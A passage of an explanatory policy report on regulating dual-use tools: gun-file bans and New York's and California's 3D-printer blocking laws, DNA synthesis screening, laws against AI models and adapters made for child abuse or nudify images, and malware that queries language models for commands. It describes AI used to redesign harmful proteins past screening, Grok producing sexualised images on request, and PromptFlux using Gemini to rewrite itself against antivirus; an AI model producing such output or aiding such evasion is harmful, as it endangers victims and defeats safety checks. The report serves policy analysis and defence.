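The national increase is therefore weak evidence of whether bans on files work. Most of it came after New Jersey passed its law and while the federal government also restricted online posting. But neither restriction applied to kits, and people could still send files they had already downloaded to other states.

Later figures may be just as hard to interpret. The federal firearms bureau, ATF, began treating many kits as guns, requiring serial numbers and background checks, and the Supreme Court upheld that policy in 2025. California says the policy has made printing more attractive. If so, the number of printed guns could rise even where a ban on files prevents some printing. In August 2026 a federal judge stopped ATF from enforcing parts of the policy against Defense Distributed and present or future members of the Second Amendment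 Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). The ruling could make unfinished frames easier to buy again, and printing might then decline for reasons unrelated to any ban on files.

Individual cases show that printed guns can be dangerous. California alleges that the gun used to kill Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024 was based on a design from the Gatalog's predecessor. In February 2024 police in Santa Rosa arrested a 14-year-old on suspicion of making guns with a 3D printer. He was too young to buy a gun legally, so without a file someone like him might not be able to get one. But California had already banned distribution of such files, and it isn't clear where he got his or whether he could have found another.

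A better test would compare New Jersey with neighbouring states before and after 2018, but police laboratories would have to record whether each frame came from a kit, a mill or a printer. The statewide totals that California cites do not separate these sources. Since 2024 the totals have also included the small devices that turn pistols into machine guns, which makes them hard to compare from year to year.

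## Printers and DNA synthesizers that must check the file

A ban on gun files works only if officials can find the people who share them. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that may eventually require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts, whoever supplied the file. Many companies that make DNA to order already check their customers' files in a similar way, mostly without being legally required to.

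### New York's printer law

New York's law was part of the state budget. LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) records that both houses passed the final text on 21 May, the day after it was printed, and that it was signed on 27 May. The votes (39 to 22 in the Senate and 93 to 47 in the Assembly) are a poor measure of support for printer checks, because the same bill dealt with drones, car insurance and immigration enforcement.

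New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans the sale or delivery of any 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines this as technology that stops a printer from starting any job until a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. A printer that cannot reach its checking software would therefore have to refuse every job, including harmless ones. The law also counts computer-controlled milling machines as printers.

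Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers, devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun, and any "major component" of a gun. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.00* defines major components to include barrels and slides. Barrels have the same basic shape as many other tubes that people print.

None of this applies yet. The state first has to convene a group of experts in printing, AI, gun regulation and product safety, who have a year to recommend minimum standards. Officials then have nine months to write rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that, in 2029 at the earliest. If the experts decide that blocking technology is not feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules unless they later decide that it is. The legislature banned printers that lack this technology without deciding whether it can work. It also didn't define "feasible", so the experts could accept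 a check that recognises only well-known designs or insist on one that also catches altered copies.

The state may also build a library of gun blueprints, including scans of guns the police have seized, and share it with printer makers and software developers, who must not publish or pass on the files. Criminals could also use the library if it leaked, so the law requires officials to protect it.

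A buyer who holds both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence can get an unblocked printer with the attorney general's written approval. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by one can sue. Only a "gun industry member" faces the civil penalty of $5,000 per product, and that term may not include an ordinary electronics shop. The two sections on printers set no penalty for an owner who disables the check, though making a gun without a serial number is already a felony in New York.

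The same budget created crimes for the files themselves. *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10*, as published by Public.Law, makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give gun-making code to someone who lacks both licences, while New Jersey treats similar conduct as a much more serious crime. New York excuses a sender who reasonably believes the recipient won't use the code to break these rules. A designer who emails a trusted colleague could rely on that exception, but someone who posts a file on an open website knows nothing about most of the people who download it.

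In New York, possessing a file is a crime only if the person intends to make a gun illegally or to pass the file to certain people in the state, such as those without both licences. This law is much narrower than the one in New South Wales, where unauthorised possession is enough.

### What became of California's bill

California's AB 2047 began as a stricter measure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June version, which would have banned the sale of any printer that lacked blocking technology or was missing from an official list of approved models. The state was to publish standards by September 2028, and the ban was to start in December 2029. The California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes another provision, which would have made it a crime to disable the blocking technology in order to make guns.

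The version that became law on 26 September 2026 is much weaker. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the official summary, which no longer mentions that crime. The law does not affect printer sales until ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard for blocking technology. California's Department of Justice must start checking for such a standard by July 2027. If it finds one, it has two years to publish its own guidance or regulations, and printers sold in the state will have to comply. If ASTM has not published the standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

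California's law exempts printers that film and television companies use only to make props. It also exempts printers that people already own, as Udinmwen reported in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026). People who share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology are protected as well. Without that protection, a company building a detector could face a lawsuit under the state's ban on distributing the files.

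The campaign group Moms Demand Action celebrated California's 3D printing law. In *Leading the Way*, the group describes the law's focus on future consumer sales as a way to limit disruption to lawful users. Kerry Stevenson, who runs a news site about 3D printing, expects the law to fail. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) argues that reliable detection is impossible and that ASTM will therefore never publish a standard.

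The rule could take effect, because a standard doesn't have to demand perfection. ASTM could publish one that required printers to recognise a fixed set of known gun parts and allowed a stated rate of errors. But companies help write ASTM's standards, and printer makers have little reason to hurry. If they do nothing until July 2029, the rule will probably never take effect.

Makers could also add a check voluntarily. In July 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence asked several large manufacturers to do so, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026).

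### How a printer could recognise a gun part

A printer's software has to compare shapes, because a list of forbidden files would miss any design that someone had altered slightly. Hash lists of harmful AI models miss altered models for the same reason.

The software first reduces each shape to a set of numbers. One simple method picks thousands of random pairs of points on an object's surface, measures the distance between the points in each pair, and counts how often each distance occurs. A long tube and a cube produce different patterns, and an object's pattern stays roughly the same however the user turns it. The software then compares the new design's pattern with those in a library of prohibited designs and gives each comparison a score, say from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect match. If any score is above a chosen threshold, the printer refuses the job.

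At a threshold of 0.99, the printer would stop close copies of known parts but miss most altered ones. At 0.8, it would catch more altered parts but also block more harmless items, such as pipes and brackets.

Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told the Associated Press that geometric search is "mature" and ready for this job. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026) quotes him but gives no error rate for gun parts. Chultarsky is probably right that the software can find similar shapes. But detecting gun parts is harder than searching a manufacturer's catalogue for a similar bolt, because people may redesign gun parts to avoid recognition.

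The check also has to run somewhere. 3D Printing Industry's *California bill targeting 3D printed firearms passes Assembly* lists three possibilities from an earlier draft of AB 2047:

- **In the printer's firmware**, the software built into the machine. The printer usually receives only movements of the print head, so it would have to work out the shape from them, often with a cheap processor.
- **In the software that prepares the print.** This program has the whole shape, but the user can switch to another program that doesn't check.
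- **Through a "handshake".** The printer accepts jobs only from approved software. This closes the second gap but could shut out the free, independent programs that many hobbyists use.

### Why most blocked prints could be innocent

When gun parts are a tiny share of what people print, even a check with a small error rate can block more harmless objects than gun parts. Nobody knows the real share, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose people send a million jobs to their printers and one in 10,000 is a gun part, which makes 100 gun parts and 999,900 harmless objects. If the check catches 90% of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else, it blocks 90 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects.

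The check stops 90 gun parts, but it also stops 9,999 innocent objects. Of the 10,089 jobs it blocks, fewer than 1% are gun parts. In general, if *p* is the share of jobs that are gun parts, *d* the share of those that the check catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of blocked jobs that are gun parts = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Reducing the false-alarm rate helps a great deal:

| False-alarm rate | Gun parts blocked | Innocent jobs blocked | Share of blocks that are gun parts |
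|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Even if the check wrongly blocked only one in 10,000 innocent jobs, slightly more than half of its blocks would be mistakes. That might still be acceptable, because a hobbyist who prints 200 objects a year would be wrongly blocked only about once in 50 years. At an error rate of 1%, it would happen about twice a year.

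Error rates could differ widely between users, which these averages don't show. Someone who prints only figurines might never have a job wrongly refused, while a plumber who designs pipe fittings could have the same part refused every time. The overall error rate could therefore be low even if the printer was useless for certain trades. New York's experts could address this by testing pipes, hinges and tool handles separately, as well as a random sample of prints. The law requires them to recommend performance standards but sets no maximum error rate.

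The 90% detection rate also overstates how often the check would catch someone trying to evade it, because a person who owns the printer can keep altering a design until the machine accepts it.

### Who the check would stop

Critics give many examples of ordinary objects that resemble gun parts. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Lieb that a harmless pipe could look like a gun part, and an S-shaped wall hanger like a part that makes a gun fire automatically. Stevenson argues that if printers accept models of hand drills, gun designers will make their guns look like drills. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* points out that a designer could also disguise a part as a piece of something larger.

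People can also avoid the check altogether. EFF notes that they can build their own printer from widely available equipment. Old machines will remain in use for years, and a New Yorker could buy a printer without the check in another state. Adafruit, which sells open-source electronics, objected to the New York proposal and a similar one in Washington State. According to 3D Printing Industry, the company argued that the proposals could damage education and innovation while doing little to stop criminals.

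Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports the legislation in both states but that "it's not going to work".

Lieb reports that gun-control groups are concerned about a different kind of user, someone who can't legally buy a gun but could print one, such as a child or a convicted felon. A 14-year-old like the boy arrested in Santa Rosa may have the patience to follow instructions but not to build a printer. Everytown for Gun Safety's *New York Shuts Down the Plastic Pipeline* describes the law as a safety standard, and a safety standard can be worthwhile even if some people get around it.

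This is a reasonable argument, but it holds only if casual users have to defeat the check themselves. Once a skilled designer finds a version that printers accept, he can post it, and a teenager can download it as easily as the original. New York's law partly addresses this by letting officials add new files to the library. Printer makers would then have to keep updating machines in people's homes, much as antivirus companies do, and the check would be weakest against the newest designs.

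If the file check runs on a company's servers, the company can update it at once, but it also receives every design its customers print, including those for unreleased products and medical devices. Mir raised this problem with Lieb. A check inside the printer keeps designs private, but it needs regular updates, and users have a copy of the detector to study. Neither state has chosen between these approaches.

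A rule about printers may be easier to defend in court than a ban on files, because people can still publish, read and discuss a design that their printer blocks. But Mir regards the checks as censorship of lawful speech, and the National Rifle Association told Lieb that such measures restrict activities the Constitution protects. Courts may not have to rule on these objections if the experts or ASTM never produce a standard.

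### Why banknotes are easier

Supporters of printer checks sometimes point to colour copiers, many of which refuse to copy money. Many banknotes carry a pattern of five small rings, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified in 2002 while experimenting with a copier. Photoshop has refused to open images of many banknotes since 2003. Adobe added that check, which no law required, at the request of a group of central banks that supplied the software.

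These checks are much easier because they look for a mark that central banks deliberately put on banknotes. A holiday photograph is very unlikely to contain the mark by chance, so false alarms are rare. Central banks also control the design of every genuine note, and a counterfeiter has to copy that design closely, which makes the mark harder to leave out.

Gun designers won't add a mark that makes printers reject their files, so printer software has to work out an object's use from its shape, and objects with different uses can have the same shape. The banknote checks still support the argument for partial barriers. Some image editors will open a picture of a banknote, but someone who thinks of copying a $20 bill at the office probably won't look for one.

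### Companies that make DNA to order

A DNA synthesizer also follows a file, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and joins the four matching chemical units in that order. Most laboratories order longer sequences from a specialist company. The company therefore sees every order before it makes the DNA, much as the provider of a hosted AI model sees every prompt.

Companies that screen their orders check both the DNA sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a close match, an expert can check whether the sequence is a dangerous part of the organism or an ordinary gene that many harmless species share. Companies check the customer because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, while an unknown person who gives a home address probably doesn't.

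False alarms are much less of a problem for a DNA company than for a home printer, which has only the file to check and no one to ask about it. The company can telephone the customer, ask what the order is for and then fill it. The mistake takes some staff time and perhaps delays the order by a few days.

Companies don't all screen equally well. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have promised since 2009 to check both orders and customers, but companies can sell DNA without joining. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The researchers had not ordered a working virus, and the companies were dealing with a real biosecurity organisation, so a stranger might not have done as well. Still,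 the test suggests that simple disguises could get past much of the screening in use at the time.

Governments have moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. In the United States, the Biden administration issued a framework in 2024 requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. In May 2025, soon after that requirement was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In his AI Action Plan, published that July, Trump also called for funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, and for enforcement instead of reliance on companies' assurances. Conditions on research funding don't affect buyers who use their own money. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require sellers to screen.

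The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules for sellers as part of a Biotech Act, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

### DNA sequences that AI has rewritten

Screening software that looks for resemblance to known harmful sequences has the same weakness as a printer check, because someone may be able to change a sequence without losing its function. Genes carry instructions for making proteins, and AI design tools can propose versions of a protein that keep its overall structure but have a quite different sequence.

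In a computer-based study published in *Science* in October 2025, a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz used AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs missed many of them. The team told the developers, who improved their software before the study appeared. Afterwards the programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

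Nobody made the proteins, so the study can't show how many of the altered versions would have been harmful, or how much the remaining 3% matters. Another experiment from 2025 shows that AI designs can work in the laboratory. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the roughly 300 they tested produced working viruses.

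The repair was quick partly because a few developers supply screening software to many DNA companies. Wittmann and Horvitz's team also withheld the most sensitive data and arranged for an independent organisation to decide which researchers could see it, much as New York plans to restrict its library of gun files. Some developers now try to predict what a sequence does as well as checking what it resembles, which would help detect designs that have no close relative in any database.

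SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, uses cryptography to check DNA orders against its list of hazards without seeing the orders or showing customers the list. Protecting privacy this way would be harder for printed objects, because SecureDNA looks for exact matches to short stretches of DNA, including variants it has worked out in advance, while a printer has to detect whether two shapes are similar.

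DNA synthesis becomes more like home printing when a laboratory buys its own synthesizer. A laboratory with a benchtop machine can make short pieces of DNA without ordering them, and as the machines improve, more customers may be able to avoid the companies that screen orders. The 2024 American framework therefore covered makers of these machines as well as DNA companies. A maker can check who is buying the machine and build in software that screens each sequence, but after the sale that software runs on equipment the customer controls.

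## AI models and adapters built to make sexual abuse images

Using AI to make a sexual image of a child was a crime in Britain well before 2026. In October 2024 a judge in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for crimes that included turning photographs of real children into abuse images, selling those images, and encouraging other men to rape children. Prosecutors could charge Nelson over the images, but they could not have charged someone merely for owning an AI model trained to make them.

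### Britain's ban on the tool

A Home Office factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains why ministers wanted to close that gap. Offenders train ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting models to each other. The British charity IWF found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The next two sections create the same offence for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence can apply to a retrained model, an adapter or a website that makes pictures on request. The images need not show a real child or even look like photographs,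 because the definition includes some drawings and cartoons. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

Whether the offence covers a tool depends on what somebody made or adapted it for. A general image model may be able to produce abuse images, but its developer made it to produce pictures of all kinds. In its factsheet, the Home Office says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, but the Act contains no exemption for developers. The Act also does not require abuse images to be a tool's only or main use, so somebody who trained a model to make both lawful pornography and child abuse images could be guilty.

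On a plain reading, the offence may cover prompts and training photographs as well as models. A saved prompt is information in electronic form, and someone who writes one to get an abuse image has arguably made a thing for that use. The same could be true of a folder of photographs collected to train an adapter, since the offence includes things that facilitate making the images. No court has considered this, and the Home Office discusses only models.

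A person can be guilty of possession without planning to make anything, but there are several defences. Someone has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what the file was and had no reason to suspect it. Someone who received the file without asking for it also has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Further defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom. A site that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know about an illegal file and removed it promptly on finding out. Adapter-sharing sites therefore have good reason to act on reports but little reason to search for illegal files themselves.

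A developer can test whether its model will make an abuse image by asking for one, but if it produces one, the developer has made an illegal image. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* reported that this risk prevented developers from testing their models properly. DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced a solution in November 2025, and the Act now lets a minister authorise suitable organisations to test models and possess the banned tools. An academic without that authorisation cannot rely on the legitimacy of the research alone as a defence.

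Nobody had been prosecuted under the new offence by late August 2026, because it was not yet in force. The official text of 25 August still gave no start date.

### Guides and "nudify" tools

Since 2015 it has been a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. The offence covered advice on photographing abuse but not on making pseudo-photographs, the legal term for images that only look like photographs. In 2023 the IWF found two guides that exposed this gap. One explained how to make abuse images with a mainstream AI model, and the other explained how to train a model on existing abuse images.

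Section 75 of the Act extends the offence to guidance on creating abuse images by any method, and section 76 creates an equivalent in Scotland. Unlike the American law on bomb-making instructions, neither section requires prosecutors to show that the owner wanted anyone to use the guide. A journalist or forum moderator could avoid conviction by proving a legitimate reason for having the guide. A forum post that explains which model and settings to use is clearly guidance. A bare prompt is harder to call guidance because its author is instructing a machine, not a reader, so prosecutors might prefer the offence on tools.

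A third offence concerns adults as well as children. "Nudify" services turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for use in generating fake intimate images. A court must decide whether a reasonable person would think, in all the circumstances, that the defendant was doing so. Calling an app a harmless photo editor would do little to help a seller whose advertisements for it show women being undressed.

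| | Child abuse image tools | Guides to making the images | Tools for fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is possession a crime? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What must the item be? | Made or adapted for use in creating the images | Advice or guidance on creating them | Something a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied for that use |
| Notable defence | No knowledge and no reason for suspicion | Legitimate reason | All reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
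| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| In force? | Not by 25 August 2026 | Not by 25 August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

The nudify offence is too new to judge. The Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only on 15 October.

### The trade in adapters

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, provides the best count of these tools. It examined metadata, such as titles, tags and descriptions, for thousands of model variants on the sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. It identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, and 96% of them targeted women. Many of the variants were adapters, and many uploaders signalled that they meant the files for sexual images. The university put total downloads at nearly 15 million since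 November 2022.

Download counts don't show how many images people made, and some people used celebrity adapters for jokes or fan art. The researchers counted tools for depicting real people, most of them adults, not tools for making child abuse images. But a study of metadata misses adapters that were uploaded under vague names, and it cannot include files that people trade privately. The count is therefore a good measure of the open market but not of the whole trade.

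People who couldn't train an adapter themselves could also pay someone on Civitai to do it, often for a few dollars. Researchers at Stanford and Indiana University studied the site's "bounties", public requests that offer a reward in the site's own currency. About 90% of the requests for deepfakes between mid-2023 and the end of 2024 were for images or models of women.

Payment companies seem to have changed this market faster than legislators did. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor, which objected to the site's adult content. The same month Civitai banned all models and images that depict real people, citing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the EU's AI Act and pressure from payment firms. Both companies acted before any of Britain's new offences existed. It is unclear how much each pressure contributed, but losing card payments affects a site immediately, while a prosecution may take years.

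The ban removed the files from the place where most people looked for them, but they continued to circulate. Users organised to save the banned models, and in July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Many of the uploads had uninformative names, which made them harder for moderators to notice and for strangers to find, but somebody had built a tool to help people locate new copies of models that Civitai had deleted.

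Nobody has measured whether such bans reduce the number of abuse images. The IWF figures do not suggest a decline. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity identified 6,310 AI-made images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% in the title understates the increase because it compares six months with twelve. The monthly average rose 2.8-fold, from 376 to about 1,052. Videos had already increased far more, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

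The charity can count only what its analysts find, so one large forum or a change in where they search can change the total a lot. DSIT also notes that a single "report" is a web page that may contain many images, which makes it easy to confuse the charity's different counts. The figures are good evidence that the problem is growing, but they provide almost no evidence about which tool to ban because they do not show how many offenders used an adapter from a public site, one they trained themselves or an ordinary model with a well-chosen prompt.

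### What an American may keep at home

In the United States, the debate has been about whether the government can ban even the images themselves. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, allegedly installed the open-weight model Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that helped it make sexual images, and used it to generate hundreds of abuse images of children who do not exist. He allegedly sent some to a child on Instagram, and in 2023 Instagram's owner, Meta, reported him. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor.

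On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed with the trial judge that the possession charge was unconstitutional. Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, reached that result by following three Supreme Court decisions:

- ***Stanley v. Georgia* (1969).** Police had found obscene films in a man's house. The Court held that the government may restrict the trade in obscenity but has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house," what he may watch.
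- ***Osborne v. Ohio* (1990).** The Court made an exception for sexual images of real children. Making them requires abuse, and a state may try to reduce demand by punishing the people who keep them.
- ***Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).** Congress had banned computer-made images that merely appeared to show a child. The Court struck down the ban because no child is abused in making such a picture.

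After the last of these rulings, Congress passed a narrower law against obscene images of children, whether or not the child exists. Anderegg was charged under it. The government conceded that his pictures showed no real child, so the reason for the exception in *Osborne* did not apply. Lee concluded that the older rule about obscenity in the home governed the case.

The government argued that offenders use such pictures to groom children, that the pictures encourage abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that investigators can no longer tell them from real ones. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, but had left open the possibility of stronger evidence that virtual images lead to abuse. Lee wrote that the government had offered no such evidence and had largely repeated its old brief, and that the judges' own review of the research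 was inconclusive. A case with stronger evidence might therefore end differently.

The fourth argument has held up best. In 2002 Justice Clarence Thomas warned that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a picture shows a real child. Lee, in a separate opinion that Judge Joshua Kolar joined, suggested that this day may have come and asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, also want the Court to act. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that AI at this scale, unimaginable in 2002, justifies reconsidering that year's decision. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age*, calls on the Court to clarify the law.

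Adapters also weaken the 2002 decision. The Court reasoned that if fake images were a perfect substitute, few pornographers would risk prison by abusing real children. It did not foresee that people would make the fakes from records of real abuse. The child-protection group PACT makes a broader version of this point in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, noting that Stable Diffusion was trained on existing images. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in a data set that developers had used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Those were a tiny part of a collection of billions, so the argument is much stronger against an adapter that somebody trained on one victim's abuse.

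The right that Anderegg won is also narrow. He still faces the charge of producing the images, and anyone who runs a model at home has produced its output. The same law bans receiving such images, so the ruling mainly helps a defendant when prosecutors can prove that he has a picture but not how he got it. The ruling does not cover altered pictures of real children, which the Supreme Court put in a separate category in 2002, so it gives little protection to the owner of an adapter that depicts an actual child.

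Gullon-Scott (2026) observes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that British law has no real counterpart to the constitutional right, recognized in *Stanley*, to keep obscenity at home. An American legislature that copied Britain's ban on possessing the tool would have to deal with that right. It could argue that nobody reads or watches a file of model weights. A ban on selling the tool would be safer, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that the right does not extend to buying, selling or importing obscenity.

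### American action against publishers and sellers

In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish can also be a crime. But a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself does not violate the Act, and neither does the company that sold him the app, unless the company also publishes the image.

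Public authorities and companies have therefore used other laws against the sellers. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, mainly for unfair business practices. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By summer 2025 ten of them had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company, alleging that it had repeatedly evaded Meta's advertising checks to promote a nudify app.

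Such lawsuits can close a site, but many operators hide their names or work from abroad, and another site can sell much the same service the next day. Their suppliers are easier to find. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudify sites in 2025 and found that 62 used hosting or related services from Amazon or Cloudflare. A California law that took effect in January 2026 presumes that a company is knowingly helping a deepfake pornography site if it keeps providing essential services to the site more than 30 days after receiving evidence about it. Public prosecutors can seek up to $25,000 per violation, or up to $50,000 if the company acted with malice.

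Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. That wording poses little risk to developers of general-purpose systems. It also poses little risk to a seller who adds a harmless feature, such as a filter for holiday photographs, and claims to have had two intentions. Britain's offence does not have this loophole.

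### Where a purpose-built tool ends

Most adapters on a public site are easy to classify because the uploader wants customers. The file's name identifies the person it depicts, the description lists the words that activate it, and sample images show what it produces. If investigators also find the training pictures, they have evidence of purpose as strong as the encouragement to kill in the book *Hit Man*. A base model that can produce the same picture comes without this evidence of purpose.

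An offender can remove the evidence of an adapter's purpose by giving the file a meaningless name and deleting the samples. An investigator then has to work out the purpose from the weights, which researchers are still learning to do, or by generating an image, which may itself be a crime. But strangers will not find or buy an adapter they cannot identify. A law that drives sellers to hide what they offer may therefore reduce casual access even if few of them are convicted. It will do much less to stop someone who trains an adapter for his own use.

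Combinations of files are harder to regulate. Suppose a mother trains an adapter on holiday pictures of her daughter to make an illustrated storybook, and a stranger trains a model on lawful pornography. Neither has made a tool for child abuse images, but if an offender downloads both files and loads them together, the result may be one. British prosecutors could argue that he adapted something for a criminal use by combining them. They could not easily charge him for possessing the two separate files, because that offence depends on why someone made or adapted each file, not on what he plans to do with them.

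General models with weak safeguards are the hardest cases for rules aimed at models built to make sexual abuse images. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Sexualised" here includes many pictures of people in swimwear, so not all of the images would have been illegal. Even so, no specialist nudify site is known to have produced so many so quickly, though Grok's developer, xAI, had built it as a general assistant. The company restricted the feature in January.

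Britain's offence on child abuse tools would probably not apply to a product like that. Members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment that would have made providers of online services, including general AI models, assess the risk that people would use their services to make child abuse images. According to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), a provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom or the National Crime Agency. The final section does not include this duty. The nudify offence could apply to a general model if a reasonable person would think the company supplied it for that use. The company would then have to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent abuse.

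The European Union went further in May 2026, when the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and gave companies until 2 December to comply. The ban covers AI systems put on the market to make child abuse images or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that lack reasonable safety measures against such use, so a company can break the rule without intending any abuse.

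This second part of the European ban doesn't require proof of purpose, but regulators will have to decide what is reasonable. For a hosted model, they can look at whether the provider checks prompts and the images the model produces, and how quickly it reacts when people get around those checks. Grok's developer could change the product for everyone within days, but the developer of a downloadable model can't change the copies people already have.

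## Malware that carries prompts instead of finished code

Most malicious software (malware) reaches a victim's computer with its harmful code already written. In 2025 security researchers began finding programs that carry prompts instead. When such a program runs, it sends a prompt to a language model, gets code or commands back, and runs them on the victim's machine. Scanning the file beforehand won't find that code, because the model hasn't written it yet. As with abuse images, it matters a great deal whether a company hosts the model or the attacker runs his own copy.

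### LameHug, PromptLock and PromptFlux

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malware called LameHug in emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry official. The program collected details of the computer, searched common folders for documents and sent them to the attackers, according to CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services.

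LameHug got its commands from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, hosted by Hugging Face (Security Affairs, *LameHug*). Google, which calls the malware PromptSteal, describes it in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) as the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. The attackers probably used stolen access keys, which identify the customer account to charge.

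In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found PromptLock, the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that encrypts files so the attacker can demand payment). ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus programs to check. The samples used a small open-weight OpenAI model running locally, and ESET had seen no attacks. PromptLock was a research project by a team at New York University, which came forward after the announcement. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the team had uploaded the program during final testing, and no major antivirus product had detected it.

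Google researchers found the PromptFlux malware in early June 2025. It used Gemini, Google's hosted model, to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and one version was meant to do this every hour. The unknown author had switched off the part that installed the new code, and the program could not yet break into anyone's computer. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

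### Cutting off the model

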